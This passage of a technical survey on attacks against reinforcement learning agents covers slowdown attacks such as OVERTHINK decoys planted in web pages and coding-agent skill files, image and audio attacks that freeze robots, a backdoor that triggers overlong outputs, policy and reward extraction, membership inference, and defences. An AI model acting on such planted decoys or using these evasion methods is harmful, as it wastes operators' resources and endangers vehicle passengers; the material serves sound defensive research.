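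Delays can also build up because a tracker, which follows detected objects from frame to frame, remembers them for a while after they disappear, so phantoms accumulate. In one test of an attack called SlowTrack, the average number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678. SlowTrack's developers reported that tracking became 454 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower. In a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, the car crashed in about 95% of cases, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. Delay may not explain all of these crashes, because the attack can also make tracking much less accurate. In the test that counted tracked objects, a standard accuracy score fell from 57 to 1.

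Some attackers would not need access to the camera feed. SlowPerception projects patterns into the scene and caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, in which a vehicle travels 37.5 metres at the same speed. CP-FREEZER sends malicious messages to vehicles that share their sensor data, and pushed processing beyond 3 seconds per frame. It also worked on a real vehicle testbed. All these attacks target perception software, which is normally trained on labelled data. A policy trained by reward would suffer from the delay if it relied on that software, but the experiments did not test such a policy separately.

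There is also good evidence against the more alarming figures. Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four published attacks on non-maximum suppression, including the one by Schoof and colleagues, across 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector the car uses. They also estimated that the models could not produce enough boxes to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Their study did not cover attacks on trackers.

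Sharing a computer can make a modest attack serious. In a system that sends difficult images to a shared cloud server, an attack called GateDrain raised the server's load by a factor of only 2.16. But the server was already near capacity, and in one case study the 99th-percentile response time for other users' requests rose more than tenfold. A fleet that relies on one remote server could have the same weakness.

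How serious a delay is depends on the agent's task. Demontis and colleagues note that a car on a highway must respond in real time, but small delays may be acceptable for an agent in an area without people.

### Small policies and models that reason in text

A car's policy network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and four outputs performs 20 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 4 = 71,680 multiplications for every decision, whether the road is empty or full. An attacker may be able to change the decision but has little influence over how long it takes. Some specialised chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attacker can choose inputs that remove this saving, but ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip them. An attacker who wants to delay the car would do better to target the perception stage or other software competing for the same processor.

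A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token of reasoning needs another pass through the network, and the model's own output determines when the reasoning ends. A question that normally takes 160 tokens might take several thousand if the input gives the model more to reason through. The main limit on the attacker is then the maximum length the operator allows.

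### Slowdown attacks on reasoning models

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid decoy problems in material, such as a web page, that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the decoy and then answered the question as usual. The attacker didn't need access to the model's weights and could prepare the decoy on a different model. Many of the decoys were small Markov decision processes, so the models calculated returns much like those in the lane example.

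The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1 used on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, from about 160 to 7,440, a factor of 46. The model still answered every question correctly. On FreshQA, which asks about facts that may change, the number rose from 570 to 7,150, a factor of 13. The factors differ mostly because o1 used fewer tokens on SQuAD before the attack, although the attack also added slightly more tokens there. Across nine models, the increase on SQuAD ranged from 13-fold to 46-fold. Kumar and colleagues measured tokens rather than seconds, but at an assumed 100 tokens per second, o1's reasoning on SQuAD would take 74 seconds instead of less than two.

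They also attacked coding agents, which read files, write code and run it. Placing the decoy in a "skill" file, which gives the agent reusable instructions, raised the number of reasoning tokens 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode running the Kimi K2.6 model. The finished programs passed all their tests. Decoys in ordinary code files raised Claude Code's reasoning tokens only 1.1-fold.

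These victims learned both by imitating text and by reinforcement learning. OpenAI and DeepSeek have described using reinforcement learning to train o1 and DeepSeek-R1 after the imitation stage, and developers of coding models commonly combine the two methods. A coding agent also observes its surroundings and chooses actions, so it is reasonable to count these results as latency attacks on reinforcement learning agents. It is less clear whether the attacks made the agents unavailable, because a programmer who can wait still gets working code, and the extra cost may fall on the company that runs the service. Availability suffers once the agent exceeds a time limit, exhausts a budget or delays other users.

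Gu and colleagues describe several related attacks on language models and the agents built from them:

| Attack | Where the attacker intervenes | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | The prompt | 6–7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries |
| ThinkTrap | The prompt | 50–100 times as many tokens |
| ExtendAttack | The prompt | Responses more than 2.5 times as long on OpenAI's o3 |
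| Beyond Max Tokens | The description of a tool the agent uses | Up to 658 times the cost per query |
| From Shield to Target | Text read by a safety filter | Up to 148 times the delay |

The figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. ReasoningBomb also reports a ratio of 286.7 between the length of the output and the length of the attacker's prompt. This shows how little the attacker has to write, but it doesn't measure how much the attack slows the model.

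Researchers have also slowed down a model that plans driving by planting a backdoor that made it write abnormally long responses when a certain kind of reflection appeared in the camera image. Gu and colleagues count this as the only attack with a measured increase in computation among those on robots and vehicles controlled by such models. Driving models of this type usually learn from example answers, which is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning.

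### Making a working agent stand still

An agent can respond on time and still do nothing. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements. The attacked models can also output a token that ends the sequence of movements or means "do nothing". The attack alters the image so that the model outputs this token whatever the instruction.

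The attacker knew the model's weights but not the instruction it would receive, so the researchers searched for wordings that made the robot hardest to freeze and developed the altered image against those. No pixel value changed by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255. Across four benchmarks of simulated robot tasks, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π₀, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same size never froze SpatialVLA or π₀, and froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time, so most of the effect came from the attack's design. All three models learned mainly by imitating recorded robot demonstrations, so the results don't show how often the attack would succeed against a robot controller trained by reward.

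Freezing a robot has a practical advantage for the attacker over making it move wrongly. When a robot moves, its camera view often changes, and the altered image may stop working. A frozen robot keeps the same view, so the attack can continue. Wang and colleagues add that people may think a frozen robot has finished its task or is on standby. A monitor that looks for long computing times would not help, because a model that ends its output immediately may use less computation than usual.

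Sound can also stop a robot. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Semantic-DoS, in which short phrases that sound like safety warnings reach the robot through its audio channel and trigger a protective halt. It caused a hard stop in up to 98.3% of attempts. It is unclear from their description whether the robot's model learned by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. The attack exploits the model's cautious response to warnings, but a robot that ignored every warning from an unfamiliar voice would be dangerous in other ways.

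Some denial of action requires no machine learning. In 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Cruise and Waymo. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. A hand-written safety rule could produce the same behaviour, so the incident is not evidence about reinforcement-learned policies. But it shows that an attacker may not need to know anything about a vehicle's software, so a threat model for a driving agent should include people who can walk up to the vehicle.

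### Limits on computation

The most direct defence against a latency attack is a hard limit on the work a system will do for one input. For a model that writes text, the operator can cap the number of tokens it generates. The cap works whether the attacker has altered the prompt, the training data or the weights, because it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. Asking the model to be brief is a much weaker defence, since the model may still produce a long output.

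These attacks are hard to detect. ReasoningBomb evaded each of three detection methods more than 98% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrails, programs that screen a model's input, and none flagged their decoys. Paraphrasing the outside text before the model read it worked better. In one test, general-purpose decoys increased reasoning sixfold, and paraphrasing cut it to half the normal amount. With decoys tailored to the surrounding text, reasoning was still 1.5 times the normal amount after paraphrasing. Accuracy after paraphrasing was 50% with the general-purpose decoys and 40% with the tailored ones, compared with 60% without an attack or defence.

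Perception software has to limit the number of candidate objects before the slow processing step. A common detector setting caps the number of boxes only after non-maximum suppression has compared them. TrackShield, a defence for trackers, limits the objects that enter each matching step. Under the SlowTrack attack, these limits cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and also removing likely phantom objects cut it to 6.3 milliseconds. With both measures, the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so a car could still receive incorrect positions for other vehicles, even if they arrived on time.

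A limit can also exclude legitimate work. It may cut off the answer to a difficult question or discard detections of real pedestrians in a crowded street. In tests of an attack called AESOP on a chain of models, an operator using the defences could either process almost nothing or discard 96.7% of the data.

### Deadlines and fallbacks

A car needs a timer that triggers a fallback when a decision is late, and the timer must keep working when the main processor is overloaded. For a very short delay, the car might repeat its last command. At 15 metres per second, it would travel 1.5 metres on old information in 0.1 seconds. For a longer delay, it could hand control to a simpler program with a fixed computing time, then pull over or stop. Gu and colleagues note that the fallback can determine whether the car crashes or stops safely after a delay.

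Testers should record the time each stage takes, the number of tokens or tracked objects, and how long the system takes to recover after the attack ends. Checking that answers are correct is not enough, as the coding agents showed. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute increase in missed deadlines, because a well-designed system normally misses almost none, which would make a ratio misleading or undefined. A busy junction can also slow perception, so testers should compare attacked scenes with equally busy scenes without an attack. To detect a frozen agent, testers need to check whether it makes progress when it has an instruction and nothing is in its way.

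### The cost of a safe stop

A fallback that stops the vehicle gives an attacker another target. If staff need 20 minutes to reach a stopped taxi and restart it, someone who places three cones an hour can keep it out of service indefinitely. A stopped car may also block an ambulance or sit in a tunnel. The time needed to resume driving therefore matters as much as how easily an attacker can trigger the stop.

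Ignoring alarms is rarely a good response to false ones. In the lane example, a false alarm that stops the car for ten steps lowers its return from 10 to 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, a loss of 6.5. If ignoring a genuine alarm lowers the return by 20, as an immediate swerve does, the car should stop whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 6.5/20, or about 33%. An attacker who sends enough false alarms can push the chance below that level, and a car that adapts by ignoring alarms will be unprotected when a real hazard appears. If a crash lowers the return by 1,000 instead, which is closer to how people value safety, the threshold falls to 0.65%, and the car should stop even when almost every alarm is false.

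The operator therefore has to make false stops shorter and harder to cause. A robot can require authentication for a remote stop command, though not for a bystander's shout. If its sensors still work, a car can move to the roadside before it stops. A remote operator can check the cameras and let it continue. Repeated stops at the same place, or soon after the same person approaches, would suggest an attack rather than a fault.

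## Privacy: extracting the policy, the reward or the training data

A privacy attack on a reinforcement learning agent may reveal its policy, the reward it was trained on, details of its training environment, or whether a particular record was in its training data. These attacks can be harder to notice than attacks that stop the agent from working. If someone puts a traffic cone on a driverless taxi, it stops in the road and its operator soon notices, but an attacker may only need to watch the taxi to copy its driving policy, which doesn't disrupt its driving.

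By 2019, researchers had copied policies and reconstructed floor plans from navigation agents. In 2021, another group identified which trajectories an agent had learned from. All of these attacks belong in the same cell of the grid as policy extraction, because the attacker acts after training, even when the target is the training data. The updated survey by Demontis and colleagues wrongly describes model stealing as the only kind of privacy attack proposed so far, and cites a single example from 2020, although there were earlier ones.

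### Copying the policy

The simplest way to copy a policy is to record the agent's observations and actions, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such an imitator, which is a classifier if the agent picks from a short list of actions and a regression model if the agent outputs continuous values such as a steering angle.

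A copied policy can agree with the original on almost every step and still drive badly. If a copy of the policy for the car in the lane keeps going on 99% of steps and swerves on the other 1%, its expected return is about 8.2 instead of 10, and it has a 63% chance of ending in the ditch within 100 steps. A copy can also match the original's return while behaving differently. For example, turning off and standing still both return 0.

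Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, therefore set two conditions for a successful copy. If π is the victim's policy and π̂ is the copy, they require

|expected total reward of π − expected total reward of π̂| ≤ δ

expected distance between the actions of π and π̂ in the same states ≤ ξ

The first condition is called accuracy and the second fidelity. A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone who wants to know the victim's mistakes, perhaps to prepare an integrity attack on the copy, needs fidelity.

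Chen and colleagues' attack has two stages, because agents trained with different algorithms behave differently even at the same task. In the first stage, the attacker identifies the algorithm. The researchers trained 50 agents with each of five algorithms, recorded 50 action sequences from each agent, and trained a classifier to predict the algorithm from the actions. In Cart-Pole, a simple simulated task where a cart balances a pole, the classifier was right 82.4% of the time on average, against 20% for guessing. It identified PPO correctly in 99% of cases but ACER, a related algorithm, in only 54%.

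These figures may be slightly too high, because the sequences were split at random and those from the same agent could end up in both the training and the test data. But the classifier still averaged 78–80% on newly trained agents with different learning rates or longer training. Adding a layer to the agents' networks lowered the average to 71.6%.

In the second stage, the attacker trains a copy with the identified algorithm. A second network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, and the copy learns to behave in ways that are harder to distinguish. The attacker repeats the process until the copy earns as much reward as the victim. With the right algorithm, copies often reached the victim's full reward, in one example on the second attempt, but a PPO copy of an ACER victim never did. For a PPO victim, the copy's action probabilities were very close to the victim's in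 97% of states, while agents trained independently with the same algorithm were much less alike.

Chen and colleagues tested the second stage only in Cart-Pole, where the agent has two actions and the attacker saw exactly what the agent saw. In other settings an attacker may see less. A person on the pavement, for example, can see where a car goes but not its camera images. They suggest that such an attacker could work from whatever is visible, but they did not test this. The second stage also takes about as much computing as training a new agent, so a thief would mainly avoid design work.

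The 2020 paper describes its extraction attack as the first on deep reinforcement learning, but Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, had already trained copies from 1,000 to 5,000 recorded steps of Cart-Pole, or two to ten full episodes. The copies had not trained long enough to play optimally, but they were good enough to help attack the original. Their attacker also saw every reward the victim received, which an onlooker normally can't.

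A later attack, Stealthy Imitation, is designed for an attacker who can send inputs to a controller but doesn't know what inputs it normally receives. Random inputs would mostly represent situations that never occur, so a copy trained on the controller's responses to them would learn little about real ones. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang and colleagues solved this by measuring where the copy and the controller disagree and using the result to move the queries towards the controller's real operating conditions.

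### Inferring the reward

The reward can also be a trade secret, since it can record, for example, how a carmaker weighs speed against comfort or safety. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from the agent's choices, and usually assumes that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action. Recovering the true reward is difficult because many rewards explain the same choices.

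In the lane example, let k, s, t and w be the rewards for keeping, stopping, turning and swerving. With the discount factor still at 0.9, keeping forever is an optimal policy whenever

s ≤ k, t ≤ 10k and w ≤ 10k

The true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −10 satisfy these conditions. Four zeros do too, because every policy is then equally good. A reward of +9 for swerving, with the other three unchanged, would also fit because driving on has a value of 10. Someone who watches the car keep its lane for a year therefore can't tell whether its designer penalised or rewarded crashes.

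Watching the car in other situations can narrow down the possible rewards. If the lane were permanently blocked and the car stood still rather than swerve, the observer could conclude that w ≤ 10s. With a reward of 0 for stopping, this rules out +9 for swerving. However, no observation can rule out the possibility that all four rewards are zero, because every action is then equally good for the agent.

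This ambiguity does not protect against policy extraction, because an imitator can copy the actions without knowing what reward they earned. The ambiguity matters to an attacker who wants to predict what the car would do somewhere new. A claim to have recovered a reward is therefore more convincing if the researchers used the recovered reward to predict choices in situations they had not observed.

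### Recovering the training environment

A policy can also reveal where the agent trained. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained an agent to reach a goal on a small map with obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still took the same detours because it had memorised the map.

They then tried to reconstruct floor plans from trained policies. The agents moved around maps of 7 × 7 cells and sensed the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy but not read its weights. Starting with random maps, the attacker worked out the best policy for each one and compared it with the victim's. The attacker kept the maps whose policies matched best, then combined and slightly altered them to make the next set.

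This search got 95.83% of the cells right for agents that revealed the probability of every action, and 89.55% for DQN agents, which revealed only the chosen action. On a 49-cell map, that is about two and five wrong cells, respectively. Generating random maps and keeping the best match already got 61–69% of cells right, so 90% is well above the baseline but less impressive than it looks.

Pan and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew a lot: the reward, the possible states and actions, and some rules about the layout, such as that walls are one cell thick and every room is reachable. They needed such assumptions because several environments can produce the same best policy, just as several rewards can.

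In a second set of experiments, the attacker had a list of candidate environments and had to identify the one in which the victim agent had trained. The attacker trained agents in all of them, recorded how well each agent did in every candidate, and used these scores to train a classifier. The classifier then inferred the victim's training environment from the victim's own scores.

| Simulated task | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Correct | Guessing |
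|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 81.3% | 17% |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 82.3% | 17% |
| Bipedal Walker | Hull angle speed | 9 | 88.9% | 11% |
| TORCS (car racing) | Friction of road and surroundings | 5 | 94.3% | 20% |

The racing result suggests that a driving policy can reveal the road surface or weather it trained on. But the attacker has to run the victim's policy in every candidate simulator, which requires much more access than watching the car drive. The classifier also always picks one of the candidates, so it is wrong whenever the true environment isn't among them.

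### Identifying training records

In membership inference, the attacker tries only to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. This attack applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a stored dataset. For example, a car company might train an agent on recordings of its customers' journeys, and a recording could show where someone lives. Pan and colleagues thought membership inference did not apply to reinforcement learning because agents usually collect their own data as they train, but this reasoning does not cover offline methods.

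Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents trained offline with the BCQ algorithm. The attacker could see only the trajectories the trained agent produced. The attacker trained separate "shadow" agents on known data, then paired their output with trajectories that had or had not been in that data. Both trajectories in a pair began in the same state, and the attacker kept only the actions. A classifier trained on these pairs then predicted whether a candidate trajectory was in the attacked agent's training data.

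In three simulated robot tasks, the attack was right more than 84% of the time for single trajectories and more than 97% for batches. The main comparison used batches of 50. On very small batches, the attack was less accurate than on single trajectories, probably because the single-trajectory and batch versions used different kinds of classifier.

Longer trajectories were easier to identify. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers trained the classifier on trajectories assembled from shuffled steps, so the order of the actions mattered too. This is slightly surprising because BCQ shuffles the steps before learning from them, but the trained policy evidently still reproduced some of the original sequence.

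BCQ favours actions similar to those in its dataset, so it may reveal more about that data than an algorithm that strays further from it. The attacker also needed the same source of training data and the same training method as the target to build the shadow agents. If that source is a car company's private recordings, getting access to it may be the hardest part of the attack.

### Language models trained on checkable answers

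Many language models now go through a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A good collection of such questions is valuable, and its owner may want to know whether another developer used it without permission.

Earlier membership tests looked for signs that a model had memorised a fixed text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no fixed text to memorise, because the model writes its own answers. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the model before and after this training. For each question, they measured how much its success rate had changed and how far its answers had drifted from the earlier version's. Four to eight answers per question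 were enough for this test.

The experiments used Qwen models of two sizes, trained on competition mathematics with two common algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. The new test identified training questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with at most 0.65 for the older tests and 0.5 for guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 7–15% of the training questions, while the older tests caught at most 1.6%.

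The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 on questions where the model's success rate had changed. On questions that both versions of the model always answered correctly, it was between 0.49 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. If every answer earns the same reward, training has nothing to reinforce and leaves almost no trace. Most false alarms came from easy questions that the model had not seen but had still improved on.

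The test needs the model's weights from before and after training, and a program that can check answers. In the main experiments, the auditor also had labelled examples from the same kind of data. Liu and colleagues found that public data could sometimes replace these examples, with an AUROC above 0.7, but results varied more when the auditor guessed the wrong training algorithm. Their full training runs went through the questions 60 times. The test did little better than guessing early in a run, so shorter training would probably leave less evidence.

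### Robots that reveal their demonstrations

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language-action models that control robots, OpenVLA and π₀-fast, on half of the demonstrations in each of four datasets. They then tried to distinguish those demonstrations from the rest.

One attack shows the model a recorded image and instruction and compares its chosen action with the recorded one. A close match suggests that the model trained on that moment. Without access to the models' internal probabilities, the attack reached an average AUROC of 0.92 for OpenVLA and 0.97 for π₀-fast. To detect whether whole demonstrations were in the training data, the attacker did not need the recorded actions. OpenVLA moved more smoothly when it saw images from its training data, and smoothness alone gave an average AUROC of 0.999.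 The smoothness test was much less accurate on π₀-fast, with an average of about 0.61.

These models also learned by imitation, which pushes them towards the exact recorded action. The first attack checks for that action, so the figures don't estimate how much a reward-trained policy would leak. The attacker also has to supply the original images and instruction, and so must already have most of the recording. The figures therefore don't show that a bystander could do the same by watching a robot work.

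### What an accusation is worth

In experiments like these, a large share of the candidates are usually members of the training set. In practice, an attacker may have thousands of candidates, only a few of which are members. Most of the candidates the attacker identifies as members can then be false positives, just as most backdoor alarms can be false when triggers are rare.

If a test detects 80% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, its accuracy on flagged candidates depends on how common members are. When 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, the test flags 80 of them and 990 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 80 of the 1,070 flagged candidates, or about 7.5%, are members. If half the candidates were members, about 89% of those flagged would be members.

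| Test | Members detected | False alarms | Correct accusations if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, single steps on OpenVLA | 70% | 1% | 41% |
| Liu and colleagues, best result | 15.4% | 0.1% | 61% |

The test with the lowest detection rate gives the most reliable positive results. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than overall accuracy to an attacker who wants to expose one person's data or an owner who plans to sue.

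However, very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. Liu and colleagues' breakdown by question type covers about 508 questions per model, so a single false alarm would mean a rate of at least 0.2%. At a true rate of 0.2%, the share of accusations that are correct in the last row would fall from 61% to 44%.

### What the owner can see

These attacks do not change the victim's weights, inputs or rewards in normal use, so a monitor that checks for strange actions or a falling return will not detect them.

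If the attacker must query the owner's system, the logs may contain evidence of the attack. An attacker might restart the agent from the same state many times, submit situations that no real car would meet, or replay old camera recordings. The early queries in an attack like Stealthy Imitation should look odd, because the attacker doesn't yet know what normal inputs are. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for query patterns typical of imitation, but they note that their own attacker uses only normal states, which makes such patterns hard to spot.

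Counting queries per account can also miss an attacker who spreads them across many accounts. Five thousand observations were plenty in Cart-Pole, and an attacker with 50 accounts could collect them at 100 per account. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, treats copying through many accounts as the main modern form of the threat. The owner therefore has to look for related queries across accounts, which somewhat reduces the privacy of ordinary users.

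Often there is no log. A person filming cars from the pavement never contacts the company's computers, and the test by Liu and colleagues runs on published weights on the auditor's own machine.

An owner can also look for evidence in a suspected copy. One method is to plant a watermark in the original agent, an unusual response to inputs that never occur in normal use. Chen and colleagues tried this with three algorithms. The copies performed as well as the originals but did not reproduce the watermark, because the attacker never saw the special inputs. Ordinary behaviour may be better evidence. Independently trained agents behaved quite differently in those experiments, so it would be suspicious if a rival's car made the same rare mistakes in the same places, though shared training data could also explain it.

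### Making a policy harder to copy

Behzadan and Hsu proposed having the agent choose at random among actions that reduce the return by no more than a set amount. They did not test the idea. In the lane example, a limit just above 1 per step would let the agent choose randomly between keeping to the lane and stopping, which halves the return. The randomness also might not prevent theft, because anyone who understands lane keeping could copy the car's policy and remove the stops.

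In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) confused an imitator with less loss of performance for the owner. They trained a group of policies that each perform nearly optimally but whose combined demonstrations are useless to copy. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a copy that averages their steering drives straight into the obstacle. An attacker who can work out which policy produced which drive may still be able to copy just one of them.

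Any such defence needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, trains one copy on the protected answers and another on versions that have been paraphrased or translated into another language and back. In a comparable test for a driving policy, the attacker would smooth the recorded steering before training a copy on it.

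### Hiding the training data

Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy which works in many environments should reveal less about any one of them. An agent that has learned to find its way around any building does not need to memorise a particular floor plan. Training on many environments may also improve performance, since the agent copes better with change, but it takes longer. Pan and colleagues did not measure how much protection it gives.

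For the robot models, Peng and colleagues measured how defences affected both the leak and the robot's success rate. Without a defence, the attack on single steps in one of the four datasets had an AUROC of about 0.92, and the robot completed about 70% of its tasks. Randomly switching off parts of the network while it ran lowered the AUROC to 0.72 and left the success rate at 67.2%. Choosing actions with some randomness lowered the AUROC only to 0.85, and the success rate was 72–74%. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but sharply reduced success, because the robot needs the same fine detail that the attacker uses.

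Stopping training early did not help much. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the AUROC had already reached 0.80, while the success rate was only 60%. Liu and colleagues also found that standard ways of limiting overfitting gave language models little protection. Altering the model's answers after generation reduced the evidence in the text, but that can't protect a model whose weights are public.

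### Differential privacy

The defences above come without a guarantee against the next attack. Differential privacy provides one by limiting how much any single record can affect the result of training. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Under this definition, no membership inference test can have a detection rate above e^ε times its false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and 10% false alarms, an attacker can detect at most 27% of members. At the same ε, if a candidate has a 1% chance of being a member, nothing the attacker observes can raise that chance above about 2.7%. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

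Engineers usually achieve this in neural networks by capping each record's influence on each training update and adding random noise. Pan and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Abadi and others on this approach. In reinforcement learning, engineers also have to decide what counts as a record, which could be one step, one trajectory or everything from one driver. If the guarantee covers single trajectories with ε = 0.1, a driver who contributed 20 of them has a weaker guarantee of ε = 2.

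The noise lowers performance, especially with little data. Suppose an engineer estimates the values of two actions, keeping to the lane and stopping in it, from n recorded drives each. The true values are 10 and 9, and returns lie between −10 and 10. Replacing one drive can shift an average by up to 20/n, so a standard method adds noise with a typical size of 20/(nε). With ε = 1 and 100 drives for each action, the noise makes stopping look better about 1% of the time, and the agent then learns to stand still. With ten drives for each action, this happens 38% of the time.

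Differential privacy also protects only individual records. If every trajectory comes from the same building, removing one hardly changes what the policy reveals about the floor plan. Differential privacy doesn't prevent anyone from copying the policy either, since others can still observe how a privately trained agent acts.

### Using the same tests to audit data

Membership inference also has legitimate uses. A developer can run it before releasing a model to see how much the model would leak. A hospital could check whether a robot maker trained on recordings of its patients, and the owner of a private question set could check whether a competitor's model was trained on it. The method is the same as an attacker's, so a threat model has to state who is running the test and what they are entitled to know.

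An owner who suspects that someone took a whole dataset can be more confident than an attacker looking for one person, because the owner can combine many weak results. For example, the owner might run the earlier test on 1,000 private questions, where it detects 80% of those used in training and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the developer used none of the questions, the test should flag about 100, and more than 130 would be very unlikely if the errors are independent. If the developer used 100 of them, the test should flag about 170. The owner could then be confident that the developer used some of the questions, but would not know which ones.

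This reasoning depends on knowing the false-alarm rate. To measure it, the owner needs comparable questions that the developer could not have seen, such as new ones written by the same people and kept offline. Without them, a high count may only mean that the model is good at that type of question. A low count doesn't clear the developer either, because training on questions the model could already answer leaves almost no trace.

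## Classifying an attack when the definitions disagree

Almost every definition counts a stolen policy as a privacy violation. Researchers disagree much more about attacks that change what an agent does. One taxonomy classifies a poisoned driving policy as an availability violation and another as an integrity violation, so two threat models can use the same words but cover different attacks. The disagreement arises partly because the oldest definitions were written for spam filters and intrusion detectors, which only accept or reject inputs.

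### The definitions

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered a program that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many false negatives and false positives that the program becomes useless, and its administrator may switch it off. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) narrowed the definition of an availability attack to one that denies service, "usually via false positives", meaning that a filter blocks legitimate traffic. They also stated two broader goals. Integrity means keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and availability means keeping them from interfering with its normal operation.

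Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021) repeat the rule about false negatives and false positives in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, a survey for engineers, and an open textbook from eCampusOntario still includes it.

In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) define an integrity attack as one that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing. An availability attack keeps people from getting meaningful outputs or from using the system at all. They treat privacy as a fourth property beside confidentiality, integrity and availability, because a leaked model and a leaked medical record harm different people. They also warn that integrity and availability attacks have similar goals and methods, and that availability is hard to define for a model on its own. Availability makes sense only for the whole system that uses the model.

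*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) defines integrity, availability and confidentiality for reinforcement learning. Integrity is the ability to learn or enact policies as the designer intended. Availability is the ability to train or act when needed, so an attacker violates it by keeping training from converging or by stopping the agent from responding to its surroundings. Confidentiality covers the reward function and the training method as well as the policy. The paper also describes attackers who extract information during training, for example by reading the training software's memory. Such an attack would fill the grid's empty cell for privacy at training time, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and cites no demonstration.

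Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and an integrity attack as one that makes the system fail its intended objectives and serve the attacker's. They classify poisoning as an availability violation if it degrades the model on all inputs, and as an integrity violation if it affects a small set of them. For generative systems, such as chatbots, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement.

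### Five attacks under each definition

The table applies these definitions, and those of Demontis and colleagues, to five attacks: poisoned rewards that teach a car to drive on the wrong side of the road, a printed patch that leaves a robot unable to grasp anything, an attack that slows cars down without crashing them, an altered image that freezes a robot, and the copying of a policy. Demontis and colleagues themselves classified all of these except the frozen robot. The other entries follow from the wording of each definition, and its authors might dispute some of them.

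| Attack | Barreno and colleagues, by their broader goals | Papernot and colleagues | Behzadan and Munir | Vassilev and colleagues | Demontis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced target policy | Availability | Integrity | Integrity | Availability by breadth, integrity by definition | Availability |
| Robot unable to grasp | Availability | Availability | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
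| Cars slowed, not crashed | Availability | Availability | Neither, if the cars brake correctly | Availability, if the service is the journey | Integrity |
| Robot frozen by an image | Availability | Availability | Availability | Availability by definition, integrity by list | Not classified |
| Stolen policy | Integrity, if the policy is an asset | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Privacy | Privacy |

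No row has the same entry in every column. The last row differs mostly in vocabulary, but the others show real disagreements. For instance, Papernot and colleagues give a car that behaves erratically as an example of lost availability. Demontis and colleagues describe erratic behaviour as a typical result of reward-minimising attacks, which they classify as integrity violations.

The slowed cars are hard to classify because the attacker may never make them do anything wrong. If a hostile vehicle drives slowly in front of a self-driving car, the car should slow down. Its policy is then working as designed and responding on time, so neither of Behzadan and Munir's definitions applies, even though the passengers arrive late.

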